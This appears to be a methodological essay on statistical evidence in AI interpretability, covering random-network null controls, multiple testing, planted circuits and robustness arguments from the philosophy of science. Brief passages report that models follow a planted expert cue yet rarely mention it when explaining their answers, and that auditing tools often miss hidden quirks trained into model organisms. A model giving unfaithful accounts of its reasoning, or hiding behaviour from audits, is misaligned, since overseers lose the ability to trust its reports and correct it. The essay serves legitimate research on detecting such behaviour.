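*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. The paper describes a similar test that ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens. Some of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive,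 at the 5% significance level. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

A correction for the number of comparisons would remove the correlations. Probes are harder to fix, so the paper compares probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised copies:

| Property | Model and data | Result against randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 IMDb sentences | No layer did significantly better, though later layers came closer |
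| Part of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | Only the middle layers did significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M, with trained word vectors kept in the randomised copies | The final layers did clearly better |

For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, so the usual comparison would have counted them all as successes. Random layers presumably preserve much of the information about which words are in a sentence, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment. The probe's accuracy shows that sentiment can be decoded from a layer, but it is little evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment there.

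The place-name results show the same thing. A probe using only the word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The gap between those two curves is what the layers learned, and it is much smaller than the gap between the trained model and guessing.

Researchers have used controls of this kind since at least 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and found that some attribution maps for images still looked plausible. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which a probe has to learn randomly assigned labels, to find out how much of the probe's accuracy comes from memorisation.

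Dictionary features have had the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its untrained starting point and with versions whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a negative control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of its word vectors.

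A language model described 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge which highlighted tokens really activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised scores was wider in the smaller models, so a false-positive rate measured on a small model can be too low for a large one.

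Heap and colleagues distinguished the trained model from its randomised versions by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model the spread grew with depth, but in the randomised versions features tended to respond to one token or a few, even in late layers. The randomised versions' features were easy to describe because they were simple. A high average description score therefore gives a likelihood ratio near 1 for the claim that a dictionary has found learned computation, and a rising spread across layers would give a higher one. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

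Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the network. Using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they trained autoencoders with some parts frozen at their random starting values. These scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts through features. The mildest restriction let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Directions could therefore turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. A near-tie with this version is less damaging than a near-tie with fully frozen directions would be.

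### Flexible maps on random networks

The problem remains when researchers intervene on a network. In causal abstraction, they propose a simple algorithm and test whether the network implements it. They look for a map from the network's activations to new coordinates, with some coordinates representing each variable in the algorithm. They then replace one variable's coordinates with those from a second input, map the result back to activations and let the network finish. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

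Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, varied how flexible this map could be. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and must decide whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. With the most flexible maps, a network with random weights scored over 80% for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately. Guessing gives about 50%, because the answer is yes or no.

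They then used the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, recording whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. The maps also matched it, though not perfectly, to fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models that cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, a flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

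Under certain assumptions, a suitable map provably exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can produce every output. It does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs. The accompanying experiments are more worrying on this point, because the reported scores come from held-out test sets.

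A flexible map is about as likely to get a near-perfect score on an untrained Pythia model as on a trained one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A linear map has a lower false-positive rate but misses variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. The lenient and strict versions above involve the same tradeoff. Here, success with the stricter linear map is much better evidence than success with a flexible one.

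### What each null tests

Random weights are one choice among several. Each null changes one thing and leaves the rest alone, so each tests a different claim:

| Null | What stays the same | What a better score than the null supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Frequency of each label | The activations carry information about the label |
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | Training contributed to the result |
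| Random layers, trained word vectors | What the word vectors already encode | The layers add to it |
| One block random | The other trained blocks | Training of that block contributed |
| Earlier checkpoint | Learning up to that point | Later training contributed |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular directions |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the fitting procedure | The result depends on the property named in the labels |
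| Random circuit of equal size | Number of edges | The choice of edges matters |

How informative a null control is depends on the method being tested. Rotating all the activations together does not change a linear probe's best accuracy, because the probe can rotate its weights to match. But rotation is a severe test of a claim that one model's activations correspond to another's through a particular map. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes such a test on four model-layer combinations from Pythia. A map passed the paper's lenient criterion if it predicted held-out activations well or if the two sets of activations had a high overall similarity score. Randomly rotating the map ruined its predictions, but 12 of 20 null maps still passed because the similarity score doesn't depend on the map.

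That is a false-positive rate of 60%, the same as for the lenient method in the worked example. An intervention test did better, accepting the genuine map in all four cases and none of the null maps. The test changed an activation in one model, used the map to make the corresponding change in the other, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs.

The choice of null can also reverse a conclusion about a single trained model. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which a supposed expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the expert. The experiment tested whether the computation behind the explanation still uses the expert's endorsement.

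In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that recovered the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Intervening on it had a reliably larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry, for all three random seeds. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels produced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect came from editing the kind of direction the procedure finds regardless of the labels. With only the random direction as a control, this result would have counted as a success.

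Differences in circuit size can also make a result misleading. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often two defensible analyses of the same behaviour give different conclusions, and compares discovered circuits with random ones. Across all circuit sizes, the conclusions differed in 73% of pairs for discovered circuits and 68% for random ones, which makes discovered circuits look less stable than random ones. However, a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 components of the model, so it can lead to only one conclusion. With circuit size held fixed, the figures were 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones.

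### How many null networks are enough

Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score on the trained network and suppose a researcher repeats the analysis on $B$ null networks. The *Dead Salmons* test uses the p-value

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + (\text{number of null scores at least as high as } T_{\text{obs}})}{B + 1}$$

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be another draw from the same population as the null networks, and any of the $B+1$ networks would be equally likely to rank first. Ignoring ties, the trained network would then rank first by luck with probability $1/(B+1)$. This is the smallest p-value the test can give, about 0.048 with 20 null networks and 0.0099 with 100, so a finite set of null networks can't support a p-value of zero.

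The p-value is not the probability that the claim is false. A 5% threshold sets the false-positive rate but not the true-positive rate. If the method detects 70% of real mechanisms, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 14. If it detects 10%, the ratio is 2, which raises a prior belief of 20% to only 33%.

A small set of nulls leaves the false-positive rate uncertain. In a further experiment, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* labels each dictionary feature with a next token that is unusually common where the feature is active. The test accepts the label if the token is more than four times as common there as in the text overall. It rejected all 16 null features. Even if those 16 were independent and the actual false-positive rate were 17%, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no false positives. With a true-positive rate of 70%, the likelihood ratio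 could then be as low as 4. The nulls came from only four kinds of construction, so the result is little evidence about how the test performs on other kinds.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Measuring true-positive rates requires networks known to contain the mechanism, for example because someone planted it there. InterpBench is a collection of such networks. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), it starts from short programs in RASP, a language designed to match the operations of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr turns each program into a transformer. InterpBench then supplies networks that keep the same circuit but have weights and activations closer to those of ordinary trained models. The 2026 benchmark built on InterpBench has 84 circuits with 163 annotated components, about two per circuit.

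InterpBench is also part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), which compares methods on four tasks and five models. Attribution and mask methods did best at finding circuits. A supervised search for directions did best at finding the variables of a proposed algorithm, where sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons.

Most of the benchmark uses ordinary models, whose true circuits nobody knows. There it measures how closely a circuit's behaviour matches the whole model's, which is a different quantity from how much of the true mechanism it contains. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report both kinds of score for several versions of edge attribution patching:

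| Method | Agreement with known circuits in InterpBench (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour on the indirect-object task (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Edge attribution, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Edge attribution, activations from a second input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Same, gradients averaged along a path of inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Same, gradients averaged along a path of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

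All four versions beat random scores on both measures, but their ranking differs between the two. The mean-ablation version comes second for known circuits but is by far the worst at matching GPT-2's behaviour. This may be partly because the evaluation fills in missing components from a second input, which favours methods that do the same. Even so, we cannot assume that a circuit that reproduces a behaviour well contains most of the true mechanism.

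A single accuracy score for a known circuit can also hide the two rates needed for Bayes' rule. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a method based on sparse regression recovered InterpBench circuits about as accurately as two versions of edge attribution patching. Their measure, the structural Hamming distance, counts false edges and missed edges together, so two methods with the same total could have very different likelihood ratios.

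Researchers can plant features as well as circuits. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth, the top-$k$ design, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the top-$k$ design recovered 99.9%.

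In an ordinary model, researchers can check a test with a positive control, which means making an edit that ought to work and seeing whether the test detects it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* included one in its feature-labelling experiment. The experiment's ablation test passes a feature if removing that feature hurts the prediction of its labelled token more than other predictions. Across four model-layer combinations, 45% of the 405 strongly associated features passed, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity but different labels.

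The 55% that failed may have no such effect, or the test may have missed it. To estimate how often the test misses an effect, the experiment included ablations of directions taken from the gradient of the token's logit. In the two Pythia-160M combinations, the test detected 90% of these directions, while 40% of the labelled features and none of the controls passed. This suggests that about 0.40/0.90, or 44%, of the labelled features have a specific effect. That is probably an underestimate, since gradient directions should be easier to detect than ordinary features. In the two Pythia-410M combinations, the gradient directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's failures there are hard to interpret.

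### Whether the rates carry over

A true-positive rate from planted mechanisms is useful only if real mechanisms are about as easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting itself affects how easy a mechanism is to find. They used model organisms, which are language models trained to show some unusual behaviour. Theirs had three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

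They trained 61 such models from two small base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using seven procedures. Some procedures trained a finished model on transcripts or documents containing the quirk. Others used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the most realistic version, they worked the quirk into the data for OLMo's original DPO stage. They also trained 96 "student" models to imitate the outputs of a model that had the quirk. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so the models showed it about equally often.

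One detection method was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator who used it without knowing the quirk reached the right answer 41.1% of the time for directly trained models, 16.3% for students of those models, and 5.6% for students of DPO-trained models. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the one family where this was tested, so these gaps are unlikely to be noise.

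False positives were rare. If their rate was 1%, a figure chosen here for illustration, the three detection rates have these consequences for someone who starts at 20%:

| Detection rate | Belief after a positive result | Belief after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 41.1% (direct training) | 91% | 13% |
| 16.3% (students) | 80% | 17% |
| 5.6% (students of DPO-trained models) | 58% | 19% |

A positive result is fairly good evidence in every row. A negative result is weak evidence in the first row and almost no evidence in the last, although the models in all three rows behave similarly. Someone who uses the oracle to check a deployed model for hidden behaviour and finds nothing has little reason to be reassured.

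Real quirks may be closer to the harder cases. Models pick up habits in ordinary training from varied data, as in the integrated DPO version, and the oracle did poorly on that version too, at 10.8%. But the study used only models with about a billion parameters and deliberately trivial quirks, and nobody knows how detection rates change for more complex behaviours in larger models. Rates also depended on the test conditions for the artificial features, where the top-$k$ autoencoder went from 99.9% to 43% when only the features' frequencies changed, so it is safer to carry over a range of rates than a single number.

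False-positive rates measured on random networks also may not transfer to trained ones. The serious alternative to a proposed circuit in a model such as GPT-2 small is usually a different learned mechanism, and a trained network contains far more structure that a method could mistake for the right one. Beating a random-network baseline is therefore a weak test. Shuffled labels help because the comparison takes place inside the trained model. Planted circuits could also help. Researchers could compile two different programs for the same task and count how often a method wrongly reports the first program's mechanism in the second program's network.

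### Trying several methods and reporting the best

All the calculations so far assume that the researcher ran one test and would have reported it either way. Suppose instead that they try five methods, each with a 5% false-positive rate, on a network that lacks the mechanism. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

Readers who see only the successful method will treat it as a likelihood ratio of 14, assuming again that each method detects 70% of real mechanisms. The right ratio depends on what they know:

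| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One method was tried and it succeeded | 14 | 78% |
| Five were tried and at least one succeeded | 4.4 | 52% |
| Five were tried and exactly one succeeded | 0.14 | 3% |

In the last row, belief falls despite one positive result, because four failures out of five would be very unlikely for methods this sensitive if the mechanism were there. Leaving out the failures would make this evidence against the claim look like support for it. These numbers change when the methods share weaknesses, as interpretability methods often do.

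Choices within a single method increase false alarms in the same way. A researcher who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 5% level should expect about seven false alarms. Trying several layers, token positions, outcome measures or thresholds multiplies the number of tests. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five tests at 1% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5%.

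This correction requires many null networks, because the smallest possible p-value with $B$ null networks is $1/(B+1)$. Five tests, each at the 1% level, need at least 99 null networks, and 144 heads need 2,879. Another approach, which needs fewer, is to repeat the whole search on each null network and compare the best head in the trained model with the best head in each null. Nineteen null networks are then enough for the 5% level, and the comparison remains valid when the heads' scores are correlated.

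Neither correction works unless someone counts the attempts. Eftekharizadeh therefore fixed the methods, controls and decision rules before looking at the test data. The study used one part of the data to develop each method, another to choose details such as the layer, and a third for a single final test. Only failures during development could lead to a new method. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer based on where the model represented the cue rather than where the intervention worked, because trying many layers and reporting the largest effect also counts as multiple attempts. Eftekharizadeh reports all three methods, including the two abandoned during development.

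## When agreement between methods adds support

The five-method calculation above assumed that the methods' errors were independent, so a false alarm from one method did not make a false alarm from another more likely. Under that assumption, agreement between methods is strong evidence. If the methods share a flaw, they may agree only because of it.

### Perrin's measurements and the argument from coincidence

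The standard example of agreement between methods is the physicist Jean Perrin's 1913 argument that molecules exist. His evidence was that thirteen different ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of any substance (about 6 × 10²³), gave about the same answer. One method used the random movement of small grains in a liquid. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, quote the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who thought such agreement would be a miracle if molecules did not exist.

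Two methods are unlikely to agree on a specific answer by chance, but they may agree because they share a bias. Suppose each method picks three of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. If both picked at random, they would choose the same three about once in 487,000 tries. But if both favour heads with large outputs, they could pick the same three whether or not those heads produce the behaviour.

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave a general account of such arguments in 1981, in which a finding is robust if several independent methods detect it. In robustness analysis, researchers look for findings that stay the same across methods, work out how far the methods can vary before a finding disappears, and try to explain why it disappears at that point. Wimsatt supported this with a short calculation, which Schupbach recounts in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. If each of $n$ methods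 misleads with probability $p_0$, independently of the others, then all of them mislead with probability $p_0^n$. For three methods that each mislead 20% of the time, that is 0.8%. Like a p-value, this is not the probability that the finding is false.

Wimsatt also warned about illusory robustness, where researchers wrongly assume that their methods are independent. Stegenga and Menon describe two cases from biology. In one, biologists in the 1950s and 1960s thought they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both light and electron microscopes, after several kinds of chemical treatment. Most biologists now think that the sample preparation created it.

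The other case is the 1944 experiment by Avery, MacLeod and McCarty, which identified DNA as the substance that transfers inherited traits between bacteria. They ran six kinds of test, including chemical analysis, ultraviolet absorption and treatment with enzymes. Critics replied that all six used the same purified extract, which could have contained up to 5% protein without anyone noticing. The conclusion was correct, but the six tests gave it less support than six independent tests would have.

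In interpretability, the prompts and the activations correspond to the extract. If 300 test sentences all share an unusual feature, every tool that researchers apply to them has the same problem. Stegenga and Menon point out that a shared assumption does no harm if it is almost certainly true. Two tools can safely use the same code for multiplying matrices, but a questionable corrupted prompt weakens the results of both.

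### What shared errors cost

Take two methods that each detect 80% of real mechanisms and give false positives on 20% of networks that lack one. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If their results are independent, both when the mechanism is there and when it isn't, the probabilities multiply:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.64}{0.04} = 16$$

Now suppose that, with probability $c$, the second method merely repeats the first one's result, and otherwise gives an independent result. If the mechanism is there, both methods are positive with probability $0.8c + 0.64(1-c)$. If it isn't, the probability is $0.2c + 0.04(1-c)$. The likelihood ratio of two positive results is therefore

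$$\frac{0.64 + 0.16c}{0.04 + 0.16c}$$

| How often the second method repeats the first | Both positive, mechanism present | Both positive, mechanism absent | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 64% | 4% | 16 | 80% |
| 10% of the time | 65.6% | 5.6% | 11.7 | 75% |
| Half the time | 72% | 12% | 6 | 60% |
| Always | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |

Even a little copying between methods makes their agreement considerably weaker evidence. Independent methods rarely make the same mistake, so if one method copies the other's result 10% of the time, the rate of shared false positives rises by two fifths, from 4% to 5.6%, while the rate of shared true positives hardly changes.

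Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, uses a formula that covers every kind of dependence between two results $E_1$ and $E_2$:

$$LR_{12} = LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \frac{S_H}{S_{\text{not }H}}, \qquad S_H = \frac{P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid H)\,P(E_2 \mid H)}$$

$S_H$ is the probability that both results occur when the claim $H$ is true, divided by what that probability would be if the results were independent. $S_{\text{not }H}$ is the same ratio when $H$ is false. If the second method copies the first half the time, $S_H$ is 0.72/0.64 = 1.125 and $S_{\text{not }H}$ is 0.12/0.04 = 3. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.375, which reduces the combined likelihood ratio from 16 to 16 × 0.375 = 6.

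According to this formula, correlation between positive results weakens the support only when it occurs among networks without the mechanism. Among networks with the mechanism, it strengthens the support. Two methods can also give more support than independent methods would if they fail under different conditions. Suppose both give false positives on only 1% of networks without the mechanism. The likelihood ratio is then 0.64/0.01 = 64, four times the figure for independent methods.

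Triangulation is the deliberate use of methods with different weaknesses. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Caterina Marchionni, two philosophers of social science, defend it on the grounds that a second procedure controls for the likely errors of the first. So a researcher should know how each method tends to fail before choosing a second one.

Two results that each support a claim can also count against it when combined. In an example from Stegenga and Menon, half the suspects in a murder case come from La Jolla, a district of San Diego. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood at the scene.

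| | Suspects from La Jolla | Other suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60% | 40% |
| Type A blood | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. Together they lower it to 33%, because suspects from La Jolla seldom have both traits, while other suspects who have one always have the other.

The tests for hair and blood have nothing in common. They have what Stegenga and Menon call ontic independence, meaning that they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. Philosophers often rely on this kind of independence. Ian Hacking, for example, argued that we can trust what several types of microscope show because the types work by unrelated physical processes. The La Jolla case shows that ontic independence is not enough. Stegenga and Menon give four conditions that together guarantee that two results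 support a claim more than either does alone:

1. The first result supports the claim.
2. The second result supports the claim.
3. The two results are independent if the claim is true.
4. The two results are independent if the claim is false.

Under these conditions, the joint likelihood ratio is the product of two numbers greater than 1, so it is greater than either. This guarantees only some increase in support, which may be much smaller than Salmon's talk of miracles suggests. Stegenga and Menon add that scientists can seldom check the last two conditions.

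Interpretability researchers can run two methods on many null networks and count how often both give a false positive. If each method gives a false positive on 20 of 100 null networks, we would expect about four shared false positives if their errors are independent, and about 12 if one method copies the other half the time. But four in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 10%, so the likelihood ratio for agreement could be anywhere from about 6 to nearly 60. This test also misses errors that occur only in trained networks.

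### Repeating a method or adding a new one

According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, results from independent sources support a claim more than the same number of results from one source, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann found in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis can fail.

In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability $r$, and a reliable instrument is always right. An unreliable one gives a positive result with probability $a$ each time, whatever the truth. Nobody knows which kind of instrument they have. Two positive results from one instrument then have a likelihood ratio of

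$$\frac{r + (1-r)a^2}{(1-r)a^2}$$

and one positive result from each of two instruments has a ratio of

$$\left(\frac{r + (1-r)a}{(1-r)a}\right)^2$$

The second expression is larger exactly when $(1-a)(1-r) < \tfrac{1}{2}$. Using two instruments is therefore better when instruments are usually reliable, or when unreliable ones often give positive results. In other cases it is better to repeat a measurement with the same instrument:

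| | $r = 0.5$, $a = 0.5$ | $r = 0.1$, $a = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two instruments, one result each | 9 | 4.5 |
| One instrument twice, with fresh random errors | 5 | 12.1 |
| One instrument twice, with a fixed bias | 3 | 2.1 |

In the right-hand column, an unreliable instrument gives two positive results only 1% of the time, so a second positive is good evidence that the instrument is reliable. If the claim has a prior probability of 50%, the probability that the instrument is reliable rises from 10% to 36% after one positive result and to 85% after two. If two different instruments give one positive result each, that probability rises to only 43% for each instrument.

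This depends on unreliable instruments making new random errors every time. The last row of the table assumes instead that an unreliable instrument has a fixed bias, which is positive with probability $a$. Repeating the measurement then adds nothing, and using two instruments is better in both columns. Claveau made this change to the model in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013) and found that the thesis then holds, though it still needs a qualification when sources are partly independent. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) treats both models as extremes and studies instruments that are reliable but noisy, or only partly biased.

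Most errors in interpretability are closer to a fixed bias than to random noise. A sentiment probe that relies on the word "awful" will do so again after retraining on the same reviews. Some errors vary between runs because masks and sparse autoencoders start from random values. Training a mask from five starting points tests whether a head was selected by luck, but all five masks will share any problem with the stand-in values.

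Dethier draws the same distinction. Collecting more data from one set-up reduces random error towards zero but doesn't change the bias, so past some point only a different set-up can add support.

Bovens and Hartmann also describe a case in which a second positive result lowers belief in a claim. Suppose an instrument has a 50% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, gives positive results 90% of the time. A researcher uses it to test two predictions of the claim, each of which holds with probability 30% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. Belief in the claim starts at 50%, rises to 55% after one positive result, and falls to 52% after the second. Both predictions were unlikely to hold, so two positives suggest that the instrument gives positive results whether or not the predictions hold. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to random networks raise the same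 suspicion, because a map that finds every variable someone proposes becomes less credible with each success.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong starting point. His main example is Brownian motion, the random movement of small particles in a liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in pollen from one species of plant, and wondered whether the unusual shape of the grains caused it. He then saw it in other kinds of pollen, which ruled that out. It also occurred in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, so it did not come from a vital force in living matter. Later experiments varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. Perrin concluded that the movement must come from the liquid itself, as Einstein's molecular theory predicted.

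On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support when it can distinguish the claim from a rival explanation that the earlier results did not rule out. The new method should almost certainly detect the effect again if the claim is true and almost certainly fail to detect it if the rival is true, so a positive result rules out the rival.

How much this helps depends on how strong the rival was. Suppose that, after the earlier results, the claim has probability $h$ and the rival has probability $q$, and every other explanation predicts the new result as well as the claim does. Removing the rival raises the probability of the claim to

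$$\frac{h}{1-q}$$

If the claim and the rival each have a probability of 40%, ruling out the rival raises the claim to 67%. If the claim is at 75% and the rival at 5%, the claim rises only to 79%. A method that would also have given a positive result under the rival doesn't change the claim's probability. Schupbach also covers rivals that are compatible with the claim, such as a vital force that acts alongside molecular motion. Ruling one out still helps, because it leaves one fewer alternative explanation for the earlier results.

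He tests three definitions of independence against Brown's experiments, and none of them fits:

- **Independent results.** Seeing the movement in water makes it more likely in alcohol, so the results are not independent.
- **Independent failures.** Two experiments with different particles can share a container, a liquid and a light source. If one of them is misleading, the other probably is too.
- **Independent support.** An experiment with a second kind of pollen supports the molecular theory less once the first is known.

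Yet each experiment was useful to Perrin. Schupbach argues that requiring only partial independence doesn't help either, because some of these experiments are far from independent. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, raises a related objection about scientific models. Kuorikoski, Marchionni and Lehtinen had defended agreement between models with an argument that requires a kind of probabilistic independence, and Harris considers that requirement unfeasible.

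Stegenga and Menon reply that their four conditions are sufficient for an increase in support, but not necessary. Their account is therefore consistent with Brown's experiments, which show that dependent results can also be valuable. Stegenga and Menon are right, but their account offers little guidance when methods are clearly dependent, as most interpretability methods are.

The two accounts fit together once "the claim is false" is split into particular rivals $H_1, H_2, \ldots$ If the results are independent given each rival, then

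$$P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2 \mid \text{not } H) = \sum_i P(H_i \mid \text{not } H)\,P(E_1 \mid H_i)\,P(E_2 \mid H_i)$$

This is the rate of shared false positives from the copying example. A rival explanation adds to it only if it makes both results likely. Suppose one artefact is present in 20% of the networks that lack a mechanism, and always causes a false positive in the first method. If it also always causes one in the second, the shared rate is 20%. If the second method is immune to the artefact but has an unrelated flaw that produces false positives 20% of the time, the shared rate is 4%. Following Schupbach's advice to look for a method that removes a rival therefore lowers the shared rate. His account helps researchers choose the next experiment, and the formula Dethier uses gives the strength of the result.

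### Objections to the eliminative account

In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), Lehtinen objects that Schupbach requires too much certainty. A scientist who is almost sure that the effect will appear again after some assumption changes must already have thought that assumption irrelevant, and so learns little from the new result.

This objection seems to confuse the probability of the new result if the claim is true with its overall probability before the test. Schupbach needs only the first to be nearly 100%. In the example with the claim and the rival at 40% each, the overall probability of a positive result was only 60%, so the test could still be informative. But Lehtinen is right that near-certainty is often unrealistic, since interpretability methods miss many real mechanisms. The argument still works without it. If the new method gives a positive result 70% of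 the time under the claim and the other explanations, and 5% of the time under the rival, a positive result raises the claim's probability from 40% to 64% instead of 67%.

Lehtinen's own account concerns results that scientists derive from models. When they derive a result from a new set of assumptions, they should become more confident that the assumptions they kept are needed for it, and less confident that any they dropped are needed. The new derivation adds a lot of support if a dropped assumption had seemed important, and almost none if everyone already expected it to be irrelevant. So changing "shop" to "store" in the indirect-object sentences would add little support for the name mover heads, because nobody suspected that they depended on that word.

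Lehtinen also notes that repeating an experiment can be informative, while repeating a derivation is not. In interpretability, patching the same head on newly sampled prompts is like repeating an experiment. Patching it again on the same prompts is like repeating a derivation, because it can reveal a software bug but nothing new about the network.

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts that Schupbach's account fits experiments such as Brown's but argues that it fails for models with incompatible assumptions. Climate models, for instance, represent clouds in different ways, and perhaps at most one of them is adequate. If so, we cannot explain why two models agree by saying that the result is true and both models are adequate.

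Harris compares this to questioning people in a room where only one person saw a murder. If several of them name the same suspect, it cannot be because they all saw it. Still, agreement should raise our confidence, because the more people we ask, the more likely it is that one of them is the witness. To put numbers on this, suppose there are five people and four equally likely suspects. The witness tells the truth, and the others guess independently. The probability that the first-named suspect is guilty then rises as follows:

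| People who agree | None asked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of guilt | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% | 100% |

Similarly, interpretability researchers may train two dictionaries of different sizes, at most one of which can be the list of units the network really uses. If both contain a feature for the same property, their agreement still adds some support for that feature, provided they would not have produced it anyway.

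In Harris's second room, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. Asking a second person is therefore useless, as in the last row of the copying table. Harris concludes that Schupbach's account cannot apply in either room, and so cannot apply for someone who doesn't know which room they are in. The last step is doubtful. Such a person gives some probability to being in the second room with everyone a witness, where the answers will agree, and some to being in the first room with a first speaker who guessed, where the answers will probably differ. A second matching answer helps tell these cases apart.

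Dethier would treat all of these cases the same way, whether they involve models or experiments. The formula contains only the probabilities of the results, so the methods' assumptions need not be compatible. Newton's physics and general relativity contradict each other, yet both accurately predict a wide range of events. The formula also gives the right answer in the first room, where two matching answers have a likelihood ratio of 3.7, close to the 4 that full independence would give. Dethier's account is the most general, but it takes the probabilities as given. To estimate them, researchers have to know how each method can go wrong, so they still need Schupbach's list of rivals.

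### The five families compared

Most comparisons in interpretability apply several tools to one trained network. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2024) analyses a similar situation in astronomy. Eight radio telescopes, working together as one, produced the data for the first image of a black hole, released in 2019. No second instrument could take the same picture, so the astronomers processed the data in several ways and checked that the main features of the image stayed the same.

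Doboszewski and Elder argue that the image is more trustworthy when different ways of processing the data agree, especially in a new field with no established benchmarks. Such agreement guards against errors in any one way of processing the data, but not against errors in the data. Interpretability researchers can go further by writing new prompts or retraining the network from a different random start.

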